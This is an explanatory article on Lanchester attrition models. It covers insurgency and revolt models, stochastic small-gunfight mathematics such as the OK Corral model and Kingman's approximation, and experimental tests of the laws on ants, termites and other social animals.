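An army with no information needs to outnumber the insurgents 14 to 1, but if it directs a tenth of its fire correctly, it needs only about 3 to 1. At that point, a 10 per cent improvement in information adds about 9 per cent to the army's fighting strength, almost as much as a 10 per cent improvement in its weapons. The calculation treats civilians only as false targets, although they may also join either side.

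### When civilian harm creates insurgents

Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, added recruitment. When an army lacks good information, it hits civilians, and some of the survivors or their relatives join the insurgents. The number of civilians hit per unit of time is

C = rR(1 − μ)(1 − G/P)

In the simplest case, each civilian casualty produces η new insurgents on average, so

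dG/dt = ηC − rR[μ + (1 − μ)G/P]

Both the gains and the losses on the right are proportional to rR, the total number of people the army hits. Sending more soldiers therefore makes the insurgency grow or shrink faster, but it doesn't change which of the two happens. When there are few insurgents, G/P is close to zero, and the insurgency grows if

η(1 − μ) > μ

Suppose that every two civilian casualties produce one recruit (η = 0.5). If only 20 per cent of the army's fire is well directed, a small insurgency grows to about 17 per cent of the population, when the army hits enough insurgents by accident to offset recruitment. If 30 per cent is well directed, the insurgency levels off at about 5 per cent. The army can eliminate it only if more than a third of its fire is well directed.

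If insurgents at their stable level destroy soldiers faster than reinforcements arrive, the army eventually loses. If they destroy soldiers more slowly, the army can contain the insurgency but not end it. When information is good enough for the insurgency to shrink, the government can win, although it may still lose if it faces too many insurgents at the start.

In a more general version of the model, the army's information gets worse as insurgents become rarer. The army then hits mostly civilians when it is close to winning, and the insurgency recovers. Kress and Szechtman showed that under these assumptions an army can never eliminate the insurgents by force.

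*Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (Kress, 2014) reports two possible stalemates. In one, the army uses little violence, but a small change in the balance of forces can quickly bring down the government. The other involves more violence and is more stable. Kress wrote that Afghanistan and Syria had confirmed that containment is the best a government can hope for, but gave no statistical test. Both governments later fell, Afghanistan's in 2021 and Syria's in 2024. The model allows a government to lose, so these defeats don't contradict it, but a model that can account for both a long stalemate and a sudden collapse is hard to test with two examples. Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers in 2009, with great harm to civilians, counts against any general rule that armies can only contain insurgents.

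Recruitment need not rise steadily with civilian harm. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, published that November, examined other possibilities. A little harm may have almost no effect until it passes a threshold, and recruitment may level off when there is nobody left to recruit. Extreme violence may even reduce it, by cutting insurgents off from the population or turning people against them. To represent this last case, the model uses a curve that rises to a peak and then falls:

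θ(C) = aC^m e^(−kCⁿ) + b

The constant b is the recruitment from existing grievances, which occurs even if the army harms nobody. The other constants set the height and shape of the peak. The model also assumes that civilian harm depends on how closely insurgents and civilians mix, so C is proportional to (G/P)(1 − G/P) and is greatest when half the population are insurgents.

With this curve, the same war can have up to three equilibria, which are combinations of army and insurgent numbers at which neither changes. The war can also cycle, with the insurgents growing and wearing down the army before the army recovers and drives them back. In the simulations, three equilibria appear only when the army's effectiveness against insurgents is between about 2.81 and 2.93, a range less than 5 per cent wide.

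Small changes can end the cycle. In one example, raising the insurgents' effectiveness from 0.95 to 0.955 ends it with the government's defeat. With a different recruitment curve, a similar increase could lead to the insurgents' defeat instead. More firepower can also harm the government if it pushes recruitment up faster than it destroys insurgents.

The mathematics shows that civilian harm could have these effects, but not that it does in any actual war. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki chose the numbers for their simulations and left it to later work to fit the model to data. In the main example, the army's losses equal its reinforcements only when about 42 per cent of the local population are insurgents, which is far from the usual picture of a small group hidden in a large population. If the outcome depended on a difference of half a percentage point in effectiveness, no intelligence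 service could measure the inputs well enough to predict it.

The link between civilian harm and recruitment is uncertain. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki warn against blaming radicalisation on civilian casualties alone without data. They cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, which found that insurgent attacks fell after Russian forces shelled villages. That finding is a reason not to assume that every civilian casualty creates new insurgents at a fixed rate, although attacks can fall without recruitment falling.

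### When revolts succeed

An armed revolt can also become a contest for territory, in which each side draws its soldiers from the people it controls. Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts*, divided the population into a share S that supports the rebels and a share 1 − S that supports the government. In their model, either side can capture places where people support it or its enemy, but it fights better among its own supporters. It attacks only from places where people support it, because its forces elsewhere are busy controlling the population. As under area fire, the rate of capture depends on the sizes of both the attacking and defending forces.

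The surprising result is that the initial size of the two forces doesn't affect who wins. To see why, suppose that the rebels control almost everything, and that the government holds only a small area of its own supporters, with a share x of the population. The government recaptures other friendly places at a rate f × x × (1 − S), while the rebels take over the remaining area at a rate h × x × S. Here f and h measure how well each side fights among the government's supporters. The area shrinks to nothing if

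f(1 − S) < hS, or f/h < S/(1 − S)

The size of the area, x, cancels out. If the condition holds, even a large government force eventually loses its territory, and if it doesn't, even a small one can recover. For example, if 40 per cent of people support the rebels, the rebels win only if the government is less than two thirds as effective as the rebels among the government's own supporters. Applying the same reasoning to the rebels' supporters gives the condition for a government victory. If neither condition holds, the result is a stalemate.

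A side that fights very well at home but badly in enemy territory can avoid defeat but cannot win. Similarly, if foreign air strikes help rebels only in places that support the rebels, they prevent a government victory without producing a rebel one. To win, the rebels need enough help in places that support the government. The same is true of training and weapons, and winning takes more of them than avoiding defeat.

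These results, including the claim that initial numbers are irrelevant, assume that people never change sides. Atkinson and colleagues also considered a population that tends to join whichever side is winning. A lasting stalemate is then impossible, because any small advantage attracts more supporters and grows. The starting position matters again, since it helps determine which side gets that advantage.

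Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test the model, but applied it to three conflicts in the spring of 2011. They estimated that at least 40 per cent of people in Libya supported the rebels. They thought Muammar Gaddafi's better-trained army would have won without NATO's air strikes, and that with the strikes a long stalemate was most likely. The rebels took Tripoli that August. The model had allowed for a rebel victory if foreign forces attacked Gaddafi's own regions effectively enough, but it could not predict whether they would.

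For Syria, they assumed that only about 10 per cent of people supported the government. To survive, the government would have to be at least nine times as effective as the rebels among its own supporters, which they thought unlikely. It survived until December 2024, with help from Russia and Iran. The case is hard to judge because of that help, and because they assumed that nobody outside the president's Alawite community would support the government.

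For Afghanistan, they used a 2007 report that the Taliban had a permanent presence in 54 per cent of the country, and assumed that everyone there supported them. The stalemate would then last as long as the government remained at least 1.17 times as effective as the Taliban among its own supporters. The government collapsed within weeks in the summer of 2021, as American forces left. In the model with fixed loyalties, the loss of foreign support could explain the collapse, but its speed seems to fit the version in which people join the winning side better.

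## Small gunfights and the role of chance

Many ambushes and patrol fights involve only a handful of people, too few for equations based on averages. Under the square law, three fighters always beat two equally effective ones, and √(3² − 2²), or about 2.24, survive. In a real fight, the number of survivors is a whole number, and the two sometimes win. The equations also never produce a winner when the sides are equal.

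A stochastic model treats each loss as a random event, so it gives each side a probability of winning. The best-known example is named after the gunfight near the O.K. Corral in Tombstone, Arizona. On 26 October 1881, the three Earp brothers and their friend Doc Holliday fought a group of cowboys there. The fight lasted about thirty seconds and left three men dead and three others shot, according to Linder's *The Earp-Holliday Trial*.

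### The OK Corral model

Williams and McIlroy (1998), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, imagined two lines of gunmen, each man "a hopeless shot", who keep firing until they die or run out of enemies. The bad aim simplifies the mathematics because, if every shot has the same small chance of hitting, it makes no difference how long a man has been firing or how often he has missed.

Suppose that m gunmen face n others who are equally good. The first successful shot comes from the side of m with probability m/(m + n), so the next casualty falls on each side with a probability proportional to the other side's numbers. This is aimed fire with chance added. If P(m, n) is the chance that the m gunmen win, then

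P(m, n) = m/(m + n) × P(m, n − 1) + n/(m + n) × P(m − 1, n)

The first term applies when the side with n men loses the next man, and the second applies when the side with m men does. A side with nobody left has lost, so P(m, 0) = 1 and P(0, n) = 0.

In *Theory of Combat*, Brown (1963) had already published a more general form of this equation, in which the chance of losing the next man can depend in any way on the two sides' numbers. If that chance stays the same throughout the fight, the result is a random version of the linear law.

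### Three against two

For small forces, one can solve the equation by hand, starting with the smallest fights. Two against two is even, so P(2, 2) = 1/2. In a fight of three against one, the lone man wins only if he hits all three opponents before any of them hits him. His chances of getting the next hit are 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, so his chance of winning is their product, 1/24. The three win with probability 23/24, or about 0.958.

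When three fight two, the first casualty falls on the smaller side with probability 3/5 and on the larger side with probability 2/5. So

P(3, 2) = 3/5 × 23/24 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.575 + 0.2 = 0.775

In a gunfight of two against three, the two win 22.5 per cent of the time. The most likely single result is that all three on the larger side survive, which happens in 45 per cent of fights.

In one-on-one duels, each casualty is equally likely to fall on either side. Two fighters facing three must win three duels before they lose two, which means winning at least three of the first four. Five of the 16 equally likely sequences of four results meet this condition, so their chance of winning is 5/16, or 31.25 per cent. The chance is the same if both sides use area fire and are equally effective, because their losses then also occur at equal rates.

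Many fights fall between these two cases. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) uses stochastic equations to estimate loss rates from detailed battle simulations, and includes the probability p that a given enemy is available as a target. When m enemies are left, the probability that a shooter has a target is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1, every shooter always has a target and the square law applies. If p is very small, the probability is close to pm, so a shooter's rate of hits is roughly proportional to the number of enemies left, as under the linear law. When p is one half, two fighters beat three 26 per cent of the time.

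The real gunfight was unusually one-sided. HistoryNet lists five cowboys against the Earps' four men, and all three of the dead were cowboys. In the model, four men win 28.5 per cent of fights to the finish against five equally good opponents. The chance that they kill three before losing anyone is 4/9 × 4/8 × 4/7, or about 13 per cent. That is too high for the result to show that the Earps' side was better. Linder counts only four cowboys, which would make the result even more likely.

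### How quickly upsets become rare

*Discrete Lanchester Attrition Models* (Hankin, 2024) tabulates the chances of winning for forces of up to nine on each side. A single fighter beats n others with probability 1/(n + 1)!, where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. Two fighters beat n with probability (2^(n+2) − n − 2)/(n + 2)!. The formula for three is longer, and Hankin found no simple pattern for larger forces.

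For larger forces there is a good approximation, which Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, derived. The chance that m fighters beat n equally good ones is about

Φ(√3 (m − n)/√(m + n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. For 30 against 20, z is √3 × 10/√50, or 2.45, so the larger side wins about 99.3 per cent of the time and the smaller side about 0.7 per cent. For 300 against 200, z is 7.75, and the smaller side's chance is less than one in a hundred trillion.

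The table gives the smaller side's chance of winning at the same force ratio of 1.5.

| Forces | OK Corral model | Kingman's approximation | Duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 22.5% | 21.9% | 31.3% |
| 6 against 4 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 25.4% |
| 9 against 6 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 21.2% |
| 30 against 20 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 against 200 | under 10⁻¹² % | under 10⁻¹² % | 0.0004% |

For duels, the approximation is the same but without the √3. Upsets still become rarer as the forces grow, only more slowly.

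In both cases, the smaller side's chance of winning depends on how the gap between the two sides compares with the square root of the total number of fighters, m + n. An upset is likely only when the gap is about that size or smaller. When 500 fighters are split 234 against 266, the smaller side has a 0.7 per cent chance, and it has the same chance when 5,000 are split 2,450 against 2,550. Hankin suggested it would be useful to know how large an advantage a side needs for a given chance of victory. By Kingman's formula, a gap of about 0.95√(m + n) gives the larger side a 95 per cent chance, and a gap of more than 2√(m + n) gives it over 99.97 per cent.

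*Some exactly solvable models of urn process theory* (Flajolet, Dumas and Puyhaubert, 2006) showed that the smaller force's chance of winning falls exponentially as both forces grow and their ratio stays the same. The result implies that at a ratio of three to two, once the forces are large enough, each addition of 30 fighters to the larger side and 20 to the smaller divides that chance by about 20.

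Luck with individual shots averages out in battles between thousands of soldiers, which is a good reason to ignore it there. Other kinds of luck don't average out in the same way. Liang and Zhong mention weather, errors of judgement and faulty intelligence, any of which can affect a whole army at once.

### Where the formula comes from

Kingman's derivation starts from a random counterpart of the quantity that stays constant under the square law. If x and y are the numbers still alive, let

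D = (x + ½)² − (y + ½)²

A loss on the first side lowers D by 2x and has probability y/(x + y). A loss on the second side raises D by 2y and has probability x/(x + y). The average change is therefore

(−2xy + 2xy)/(x + y) = 0

D goes up and down at random, but its expected value after the next casualty always equals its current value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

The variance of each step is 4xy, which is close to (x + y)² as long as the sides are nearly equal. The total number of fighters falls by one at each step, from N = m + n towards zero. Summing the squares of these totals gives a variance of about N³/3 for the whole fight, and a standard deviation of about √(N³/3).

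D starts at about (m − n)N, and the first side wins if D is positive at the end. Since the final value is the sum of many small random changes, it should be roughly normal. The first side's chance is then Φ of the starting value divided by the standard deviation:

(m − n)N / √(N³/3) = √3 (m − n)/√N

This is only an outline. Kingman's proof uses a family of similar quantities, which together determine the shape of the final distribution.

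Flajolet and colleagues found an exact answer that leads to the same formula. The chance that m fighters beat n equals the chance that a shuffled deck of m + n numbered cards has fewer than m rises, which are places where a higher card directly follows a lower one. For two against three, 27 of the 120 possible orders of five cards have fewer than two rises, so the two fighters have a 22.5 per cent chance of winning.

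By a classical result, this is also the chance that m + n random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than m. Such a sum averages (m + n)/2 and has a standard deviation of √((m + n)/12), which gives Kingman's formula. The chance that 20 fighters beat 30 is therefore the chance that 50 random numbers add up to less than 20, when their total averages 25 and has a standard deviation of about 2.

### How many survive

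An even fight in the OK Corral model usually ends with a clear winner. Once luck gives one side a lead, that side is more likely to inflict the next casualty, so the lead tends to grow. Williams and McIlroy found that when m fighters face m others, the average number of survivors is about 1.05 × m^(3/4), so if both forces are 16 times as large, there are only about eight times as many survivors on average.

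The power of 3/4 follows from the size of D at the end of the fight. When one side has nobody left and the other has S survivors, the size of D is S(S + 1), or roughly S². Its typical size in an even fight is about N^(3/2), so S is about the square root of that, N^(3/4). Williams and McIlroy gave a heuristic argument of this kind, and Kingman proved the result.

They also compared the average number of survivors with the square law's prediction for forces totalling 16,384:

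| Forces | Survivors under the square law | Average survivors in the OK Corral model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 against 8,192 | 0 | 904 |
| 8,200 against 8,184 | 512 | 915 |
| 8,224 against 8,160 | 1,024 | 1,059 |
| 8,320 against 8,064 | 2,048 | 2,024 |
| 8,704 against 7,680 | 4,096 | 4,093 |

The square root of 16,384 is 128. When the gap is much smaller than 128, the square law badly underestimates the number of survivors. When the gap is 256, its estimate is off by only about 1 per cent.

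The number of survivors varies widely around the average. Kingman showed that in an even fight with N fighters in total, the probability of no more than λN^(3/4) survivors approaches 2Φ(λ²√3) − 1 as N grows, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 100 against 100, the average is about 33 survivors, but one fight in ten leaves fewer than about 14 and one in ten leaves more than about 51. If the same 200 people fought one-on-one duels, the average would be only about 11, because being ahead would not make a side more likely to win the next duel.

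Kingman and Volkov (2003), in *Solution to the OK Corral Model via Decoupling of Friedman's Urn*, worked out the exact probability of each number of survivors in an even fight. When 20 fight 20, the chance of exactly five survivors is 5.4 per cent. They related the gunfight to Friedman's urn run backwards. In the urn model, one draws a ball at random from a container of black and white balls, puts it back and adds a ball of the other colour. Reversing a sequence of draws that builds up the two colours gives a gunfight that wears down the two sides, and the probabilities of the two sequences differ only by a simple factor that depends on where they start and end. Their general formula for survivors contained a mistake, which they corrected in 2019, but the 5.4 per cent figure was right.

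Kingman (2002), in *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare*, extended the survivor result to a more general model of battle.

### Unequal skill

If each of the m fighters on one side has effectiveness a, and each of the n fighters on the other has effectiveness b, the next casualty is on the second side with probability am/(am + bn). This case also has exact solutions. Kuba (2010) gave the full distribution of survivors in *On Sampling Without Replacement and OK-Corral Urn Models*. Kuba and Panholzer (2011) pointed out in *On Death Processes and Urn Models* that Wolfgang Stadje had solved a very general version earlier, apparently without the other researchers noticing.

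Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, used a simpler method that gives each side its own clock, measuring imaginary time rather than the real length of the fight. While a side has k fighters of effectiveness a, its next loss comes after a random time that averages ak. The two clocks are independent, yet the order of the casualties has exactly the same probabilities as in the original model. For example, when three fighters face two, all of effectiveness 1, the average waits are 3 and 2, and the smaller side suffers the first loss with probability 3/5.

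The side that lasts longer by its own clock wins. So the first side's chance of winning is

P = ∫ h(T) s(T) dT

Here h(T) is the probability density for the enemy losing its last fighter at time T, and s(T) is the probability that the first side still has someone left at that time. The integral sums over every time at which the enemy could run out first.

This also gives an intuitive reason for the square law. The average time that m fighters last is a(1 + 2 + … + m), or about ½am², which is half their fighting strength. With large forces, both times are roughly normal, and the chance that the first side wins is about

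Φ((½am² − ½bn²) / √((a²m³ + b²n³)/3))

For equal fighters at 30 against 20, Kearney and Martin's formula gives the smaller side a 1.0 per cent chance of winning. Kingman's formula is closer to the true figure of 0.7 per cent, but Kearney and Martin's allows for differences in skill.

One of Kearney and Martin's examples has 12 fighters against eight who are twice as effective. Under the square law, the fighting strengths are 144 and 128, so the 12 always win. In the random model, they win 57.5 per cent of the time. If the same forces fought duels, the eight would win about 72 per cent of the time. Kearney and Martin also suggest a mixed model in which a side's firepower rises with its numbers but eventually levels off, so that small fights follow the square law and large, crowded ones follow the linear law.

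When forces are very small, the outnumbered side needs slightly less skill to break even than the square law suggests. Two fighters who face three need to be about 2.1 times as effective to have an even chance of winning, compared with 2.25 times under the square law.

### What helps a small force

The same advantage can be worth very different amounts in a fight between five people and a fight between fifty:

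| Circumstances | Chance that 2 beat 3 | Chance that 20 beat 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, aimed fire | 22.5% | 0.7% |
| Equal skill, duels | 31.3% | 7.6% |
| Equal skill, aimed fire, smaller side makes the first kill | 50% | 1.3% |
| Smaller side twice as effective, aimed fire | 47.6% | 37% |
| Smaller side twice as effective, duels | 59% | 83% |

Early luck matters a great deal in the smallest fights. When two fight three, the two have an even chance of winning if the other side takes the first casualty, but only a 1 in 24 chance if they take it themselves. An ambush can give the two the first kill without relying on luck, and one kill before the enemy can fire back helps them slightly more than doubling their skill would. In a fight of 20 against 30, one early kill makes little difference, and the smaller side would need ten to make the fight even.

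Skill is a more reliable advantage because it affects every exchange of fire. Duels help the smaller side at equal skill, but they help it most when its fighters are more skilled. Twenty fighters who are each twice as effective as their 30 opponents are still the underdogs under aimed fire, but they are strong favourites in duels. A small but better force therefore has much to gain from a doorway or narrow street that stops its enemies from firing at it together.

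These figures come from a simple model, and nobody has tested them on a large collection of real gunfights. People take cover, reload and aim better as they find the range, so the chance of a hit changes during the fight. Wounded men may also keep shooting, which the model leaves out.

### Early surrender and withdrawal

Few fights continue until one side is dead. Hankin studied a version in which the forces are fleets of equal ships, and a fleet surrenders as soon as it is two ships behind. If n ships fight n − 1, the larger fleet wins with probability

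(3n − 1)/(4n − 2)

This is the larger fleet's chance, although Hankin's paper gives it as the smaller fleet's. For three ships against two, it is 80 per cent, slightly more than the 77.5 per cent in a fight to the finish.

For large fleets, the surrender rule matters far more. A fleet of 1,001 that fights 1,000 to the finish wins about 51.5 per cent of the time. If either side surrenders when it is two ships behind, the larger fleet wins 75 per cent of the time. With so many ships, each sinking is almost a coin toss, but the smaller fleet starts one ship behind and can fall only one further behind before surrendering. If a fleet surrenders only when it is three behind, the larger fleet's chance falls to about two thirds. A smaller force that surrenders quickly loses much of its chance to recover from early bad luck.

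An option to withdraw can still be valuable if the smaller side uses it selectively. Suppose two fighters face three and agree that if one of them is the first to die, the other will leave, but otherwise they will fight to the end. They win 20 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.5) instead of 22.5 per cent, but the chance that both die falls from 77.5 to 20 per cent. Their chance of winning falls only slightly because a lone survivor against three would almost certainly have lost.

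An outnumbered force has even less reason to wait for its luck to change when both sides are larger. To win, the smaller side must first draw level, and at equal skill it then has an even chance, so it draws level twice as often as it wins. With 20 against 30, it draws level only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The calculation for two against three assumes that the survivor can get away safely, so a small force has to plan its escape route before the fight starts.

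## Battles between ants and other social animals

Biologists can test Lanchester's laws by experiment, whereas analysts of war cannot rerun a battle such as Kursk with half as many German soldiers. A biologist can put 40 termites from one colony in a dish with ten from another, count the dead, and then repeat the fight with the numbers reversed. Ants and termites suit such experiments because they fight to the death in large groups. The workers that fight generally leave no offspring of their own, so evolution can favour workers that die for the colony.

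Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge suggested in 1993 that Lanchester's laws could explain how ants fight. One of their examples was army ants, which raid in huge numbers although each worker is smaller than its prey. A colony has a limited amount of food to turn into workers, so it can raise many small ones or a few large ones. Franks and Partridge used body size to measure a worker's fighting ability. If a colony raises twice as many workers at half the size, its fighting strength doubles under the square law (2² × ½ = 2) and stays the same under the linear law (2 × ½ = 1).

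In 1994, Franks and Partridge also used the square law to explain why army ant colonies reproduce by splitting. Terrence McGlynn later suggested the law as one possible reason why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their relatives. Whitehouse and Jaffe, in *Ant wars*, found that leaf-cutting ants sent many large soldiers against a simulated vertebrate but relied on small workers against rival ants. These observations have other possible explanations, and in some species the larger workers are the most likely to fight. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, knew of no study that had tested whether either law correctly predicted casualties in any animal but humans.

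### Fighters that defend themselves

They also thought that Lanchester's equations were wrong for animals. A better rifle protects its owner only by killing enemies sooner, because it cannot stop their bullets. Ants grapple and bite, so an ant that is good at injuring others is probably also hard to injure. To allow for this, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed equations that can be written as

dR/dt = −(g / r^(λ−1)) R^(2−α) G

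dG/dt = −(r / g^(λ−1)) G^(2−α) R

Here r and g measure the fighting ability of each red and green animal, which depends on traits like size and strength. The exponent α is the same as before, and λ describes how much ability matters. If λ = 1, ability helps only in attack, and the equations reduce to the square law when α = 2 and the linear law when α = 1. If λ = 2, doubling the reds' ability doubles the greens' rate of loss and halves the reds'.

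Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

r^λ R^α − g^λ G^α = constant

so a side outnumbered n to one needs n^(α/λ) times the enemy's ability to break even. With α = 2 and λ = 2, a side outnumbered two to one needs only twice the ability, instead of four times.

This weakens the argument for small workers. If a colony uses the same amount of food to raise k times as many workers, each 1/k the size, its fighting strength changes by a factor of k^(α−λ). Small workers are therefore an advantage only if α is greater than λ. Even under the square law, where α = 2, they give the colony no advantage when λ = 2.

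The link between attack and defence matters less if one measures ability by the results of fights. When λ = 2, animals with twice the ability kill four enemies for each loss in a fight between equal numbers. Under the square law, a side outnumbered two to one still needs fighters who could achieve that ratio against equal numbers, but they need only twice the ability to do so.

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons gave two more reasons to expect numbers to count for less among animals. In close combat, a larger group meets the enemy more often, so its losses probably rise with its own size, which lowers α. There are also likely to be diminishing returns, because the tenth ant to attack an opponent adds less than the second. They represented this with a death rate per animal that rises with the enemy's numerical advantage but levels off. If A is the force ratio at which the death rate reaches half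 its maximum, a side outnumbered n to one needs

[n(1 + An)/(n + A)]^(1/λ)

times the enemy's ability. The table shows how much the assumptions matter.

| Assumptions | Outnumbered 2 to 1 | Outnumbered 3 to 1 | Outnumbered 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, λ = 1 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| Diminishing returns (A = 3), λ = 1 | 2.8 | 5 | 24 |
| Linear law, λ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Square law, λ = 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
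| Diminishing returns (A = 3), λ = 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Linear law, λ = 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

To estimate α, they suggested taking workers of a fixed size from two colonies and making them fight at several force ratios. Since the ants' abilities stay the same, the correct α is the one for which

(R₀^α − R^α) / (G₀^α − G^α)

is most nearly constant, whatever the starting numbers.

They also suggested comparing short fights with long ones, because under the square law the larger side's advantage grows during the fight. When 40 animals fight ten equally good ones, the larger side at first loses one animal for every four it kills, but it has lost only about 1.3 in total by the time it has killed all ten. Numbers could also help if one animal holds an opponent still while another bites it, but that advantage would be present from the first death.

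### Counting the dead

Plowes and Adams published the first such test in 2005, using the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*. They measured deaths in fights at different force ratios and found that a group's fighting strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, so α was close to 1 and the square law did not fit. The relative losses of the two sides did not depend strongly on which side was larger.

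Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles between termites from six colonies in Costa Rica. Each battle put 50 workers from two colonies in a small dish, split 40 to 10, 25 to 25 or 10 to 40. Each colony fought only one other, three times at each ratio. The experiment used workers, which attack and defend with their jaws, because the soldiers of this species shoot a sticky substance that works better on ants than on other termites. As a control, the researchers kept painted and unpainted workers from the same colony in separate dishes for 12 hours. No more than two died, so fighting probably caused almost all the deaths in the battles.

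If all fighters are equally good, 40 termites that kill an entire group of ten should lose about 1.3 termites under the square law and ten under the linear law. Clifton and colleagues found that the larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Their videos also did not support Lanchester's explanation for the advantage. He assumed that each fighter kills at a constant rate, however many comrades it has, but a termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates nearby. This gave the larger group a disproportionate advantage, which suggests that α was between 1 and 2.

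A similar effect may explain an odd result in *Discovering Native Ant Species*, a study of native ants that might help to control fire ants. It compared fights of one against one, three against three, five against five and ten against ten. Under both of Lanchester's laws, doubling the size of both groups should not change which side does better. But the native ant *Iridomyrmex anceps* did worse than the fire ants as the groups grew to five and ten. After 36 hours of ten against ten, nearly 75 per cent of the native ants were dead, compared with 15 per cent of the fire ants. If fire ants gain more than their opponents from having nestmates nearby, their relative effectiveness depends on group size, and measurements from duels will not predict the results of larger battles.

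Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, counted deaths each hour for up to five hours in fights between two species of *Lasius* ants from Tuscany. The native *L. paralienus* is slightly larger and stronger in duels, while the invasive *L. neglectus* is more aggressive and cooperates in attacks. The researchers used seven combinations of starting numbers and repeated each five times. These are the average deaths:

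| Native against invasive ants | Native deaths | Invasive deaths | Invasive deaths per native death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 against 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 5 against 11 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 against 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 against 13 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 against 14 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 against 15 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Based on the casualties in the fight between equal numbers, the invasive ants should lose the same share of their group as their opponents at a force ratio of about 2.7 under the linear law, or about 1.4 under the square law. They lost the larger share at every ratio up to 2.6 and the smaller share at 2.8 and 3, so the break-even ratio was close to the linear law's prediction.

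However, the linear law also implies a constant number of invasive deaths per native death at every force ratio, and that number fell sharply when the invasive ants increased from 13 to 14. Neither law describes the results well. Some of the drop is probably luck, because each row is an average of only five fights between a few ants. Chance must also explain at least part of the native ants' success at five against ten.

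Santarlasci and colleagues also filmed 20 one-hour fights of ten against ten. Two or three invasive ants often attacked a native ant together, but native ants never attacked an invader together. The largest fighting groups had four ants, so no ant had more than three opponents at once. This supports the idea of diminishing returns, since a group could not keep putting more attackers on each enemy as it grew. To include these details, the researchers replaced Lanchester's equations with a model borrowed from chemistry, in which ants join and leave fighting groups as atoms join and leave molecules.

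Wood ants provide some evidence that larger groups have an advantage. Batchelor and Briffa found in 2011 that individuals in smaller groups fought harder but died faster. This tests losses, but it does not establish the square law, because a smaller group of equally good fighters also loses a larger share of its members under the linear law, where both sides lose the same number.

### Who wins and who attacks

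Many studies of other animals record who wins contests in which no animals die. In *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish*, Černý, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded which fish drove others away among 23 kinds off the Polynesian island of Mo'orea. They found support for the linear law, but a simpler model that used only body size did better than either law. At least 389 of the 485 encounters were one against one, where both laws predict only that the better fighter wins. The data therefore contained little information about how numbers affect the outcome.

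Černý and colleagues also criticised a 2004 attempt by Shelley and colleagues to test the square law using dominance in birds. The statistical model used unsquared group size and left out differences in fighting ability between species, so it tested a special case of the linear law instead. The study found that larger birds tended to be better fighters, but this is compatible with both laws.

The best-known study of chimpanzees' decisions to attack is *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002), which analysed experiments in which researchers played recorded calls to wild chimpanzees. A model based on the square law predicted when the chimpanzees were willing to enter a contest. It also predicted that, when both sides have several members, chimpanzees should enter only if they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to 1. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons objected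 that the analysis showed only that group size mattered, because it did not compare the square law with lower values of α. The experiments tested willingness to fight, so even a perfect fit would not show how many chimpanzees would have died.

Lions also seem to consider the odds. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* describes an experiment by Karen McComb and colleagues in which lionesses were less likely to approach the recorded roars of three intruders than those of one. Animals that avoid fights they would lose make the square law harder to test in the wild, just as commanders' choices make it harder to test against records of human battles.

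In contests between groups of animals, the larger group usually wins. *Assessment during Intergroup Contests* (Green, Briffa and Cant, 2021) calls group size the best-supported single predictor of success but mentions exceptions. Wolf packs with more males could beat larger packs, and group size did not predict the winner among greater anis, a kind of bird. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) used 19 years of data on banded mongooses and found that a group's chance of winning depended most on its number of males and the age of its oldest male. Age may matter because older males have more experience of fighting.

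Vervet monkeys are another exception. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reports that larger groups of vervets were more spread out, and that spread-out groups were less likely to win. In its mathematical model, poor coordination can cancel the advantage of numbers. A group's size can therefore overstate how many animals take part in a fight, just as an army's roster can overstate how many soldiers do.

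These studies show that numbers often help, but almost all of their results fit either α = 1 or α = 2, because a larger group of equally good fighters should win under both laws.

### Obstacles

The best test of Lanchester's reasoning, rather than his exact exponents, is to keep the fighters the same and change how many can reach an opponent at once. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, did this with Australian meat ants and Argentine ants. Meat ants are much larger and win every one-on-one fight, but Argentine ants live in huge colonies and have invaded many countries.

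Each battle had 20 meat ants and between five and 200 Argentine ants. Some took place in plain plastic containers, and others in the same containers with narrow strips of wood glued to the floor that formed lanes. According to Professional Pest Manager, a trade magazine, the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, but more meat ants died when they faced more enemies. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with lanes than in the plain ones.

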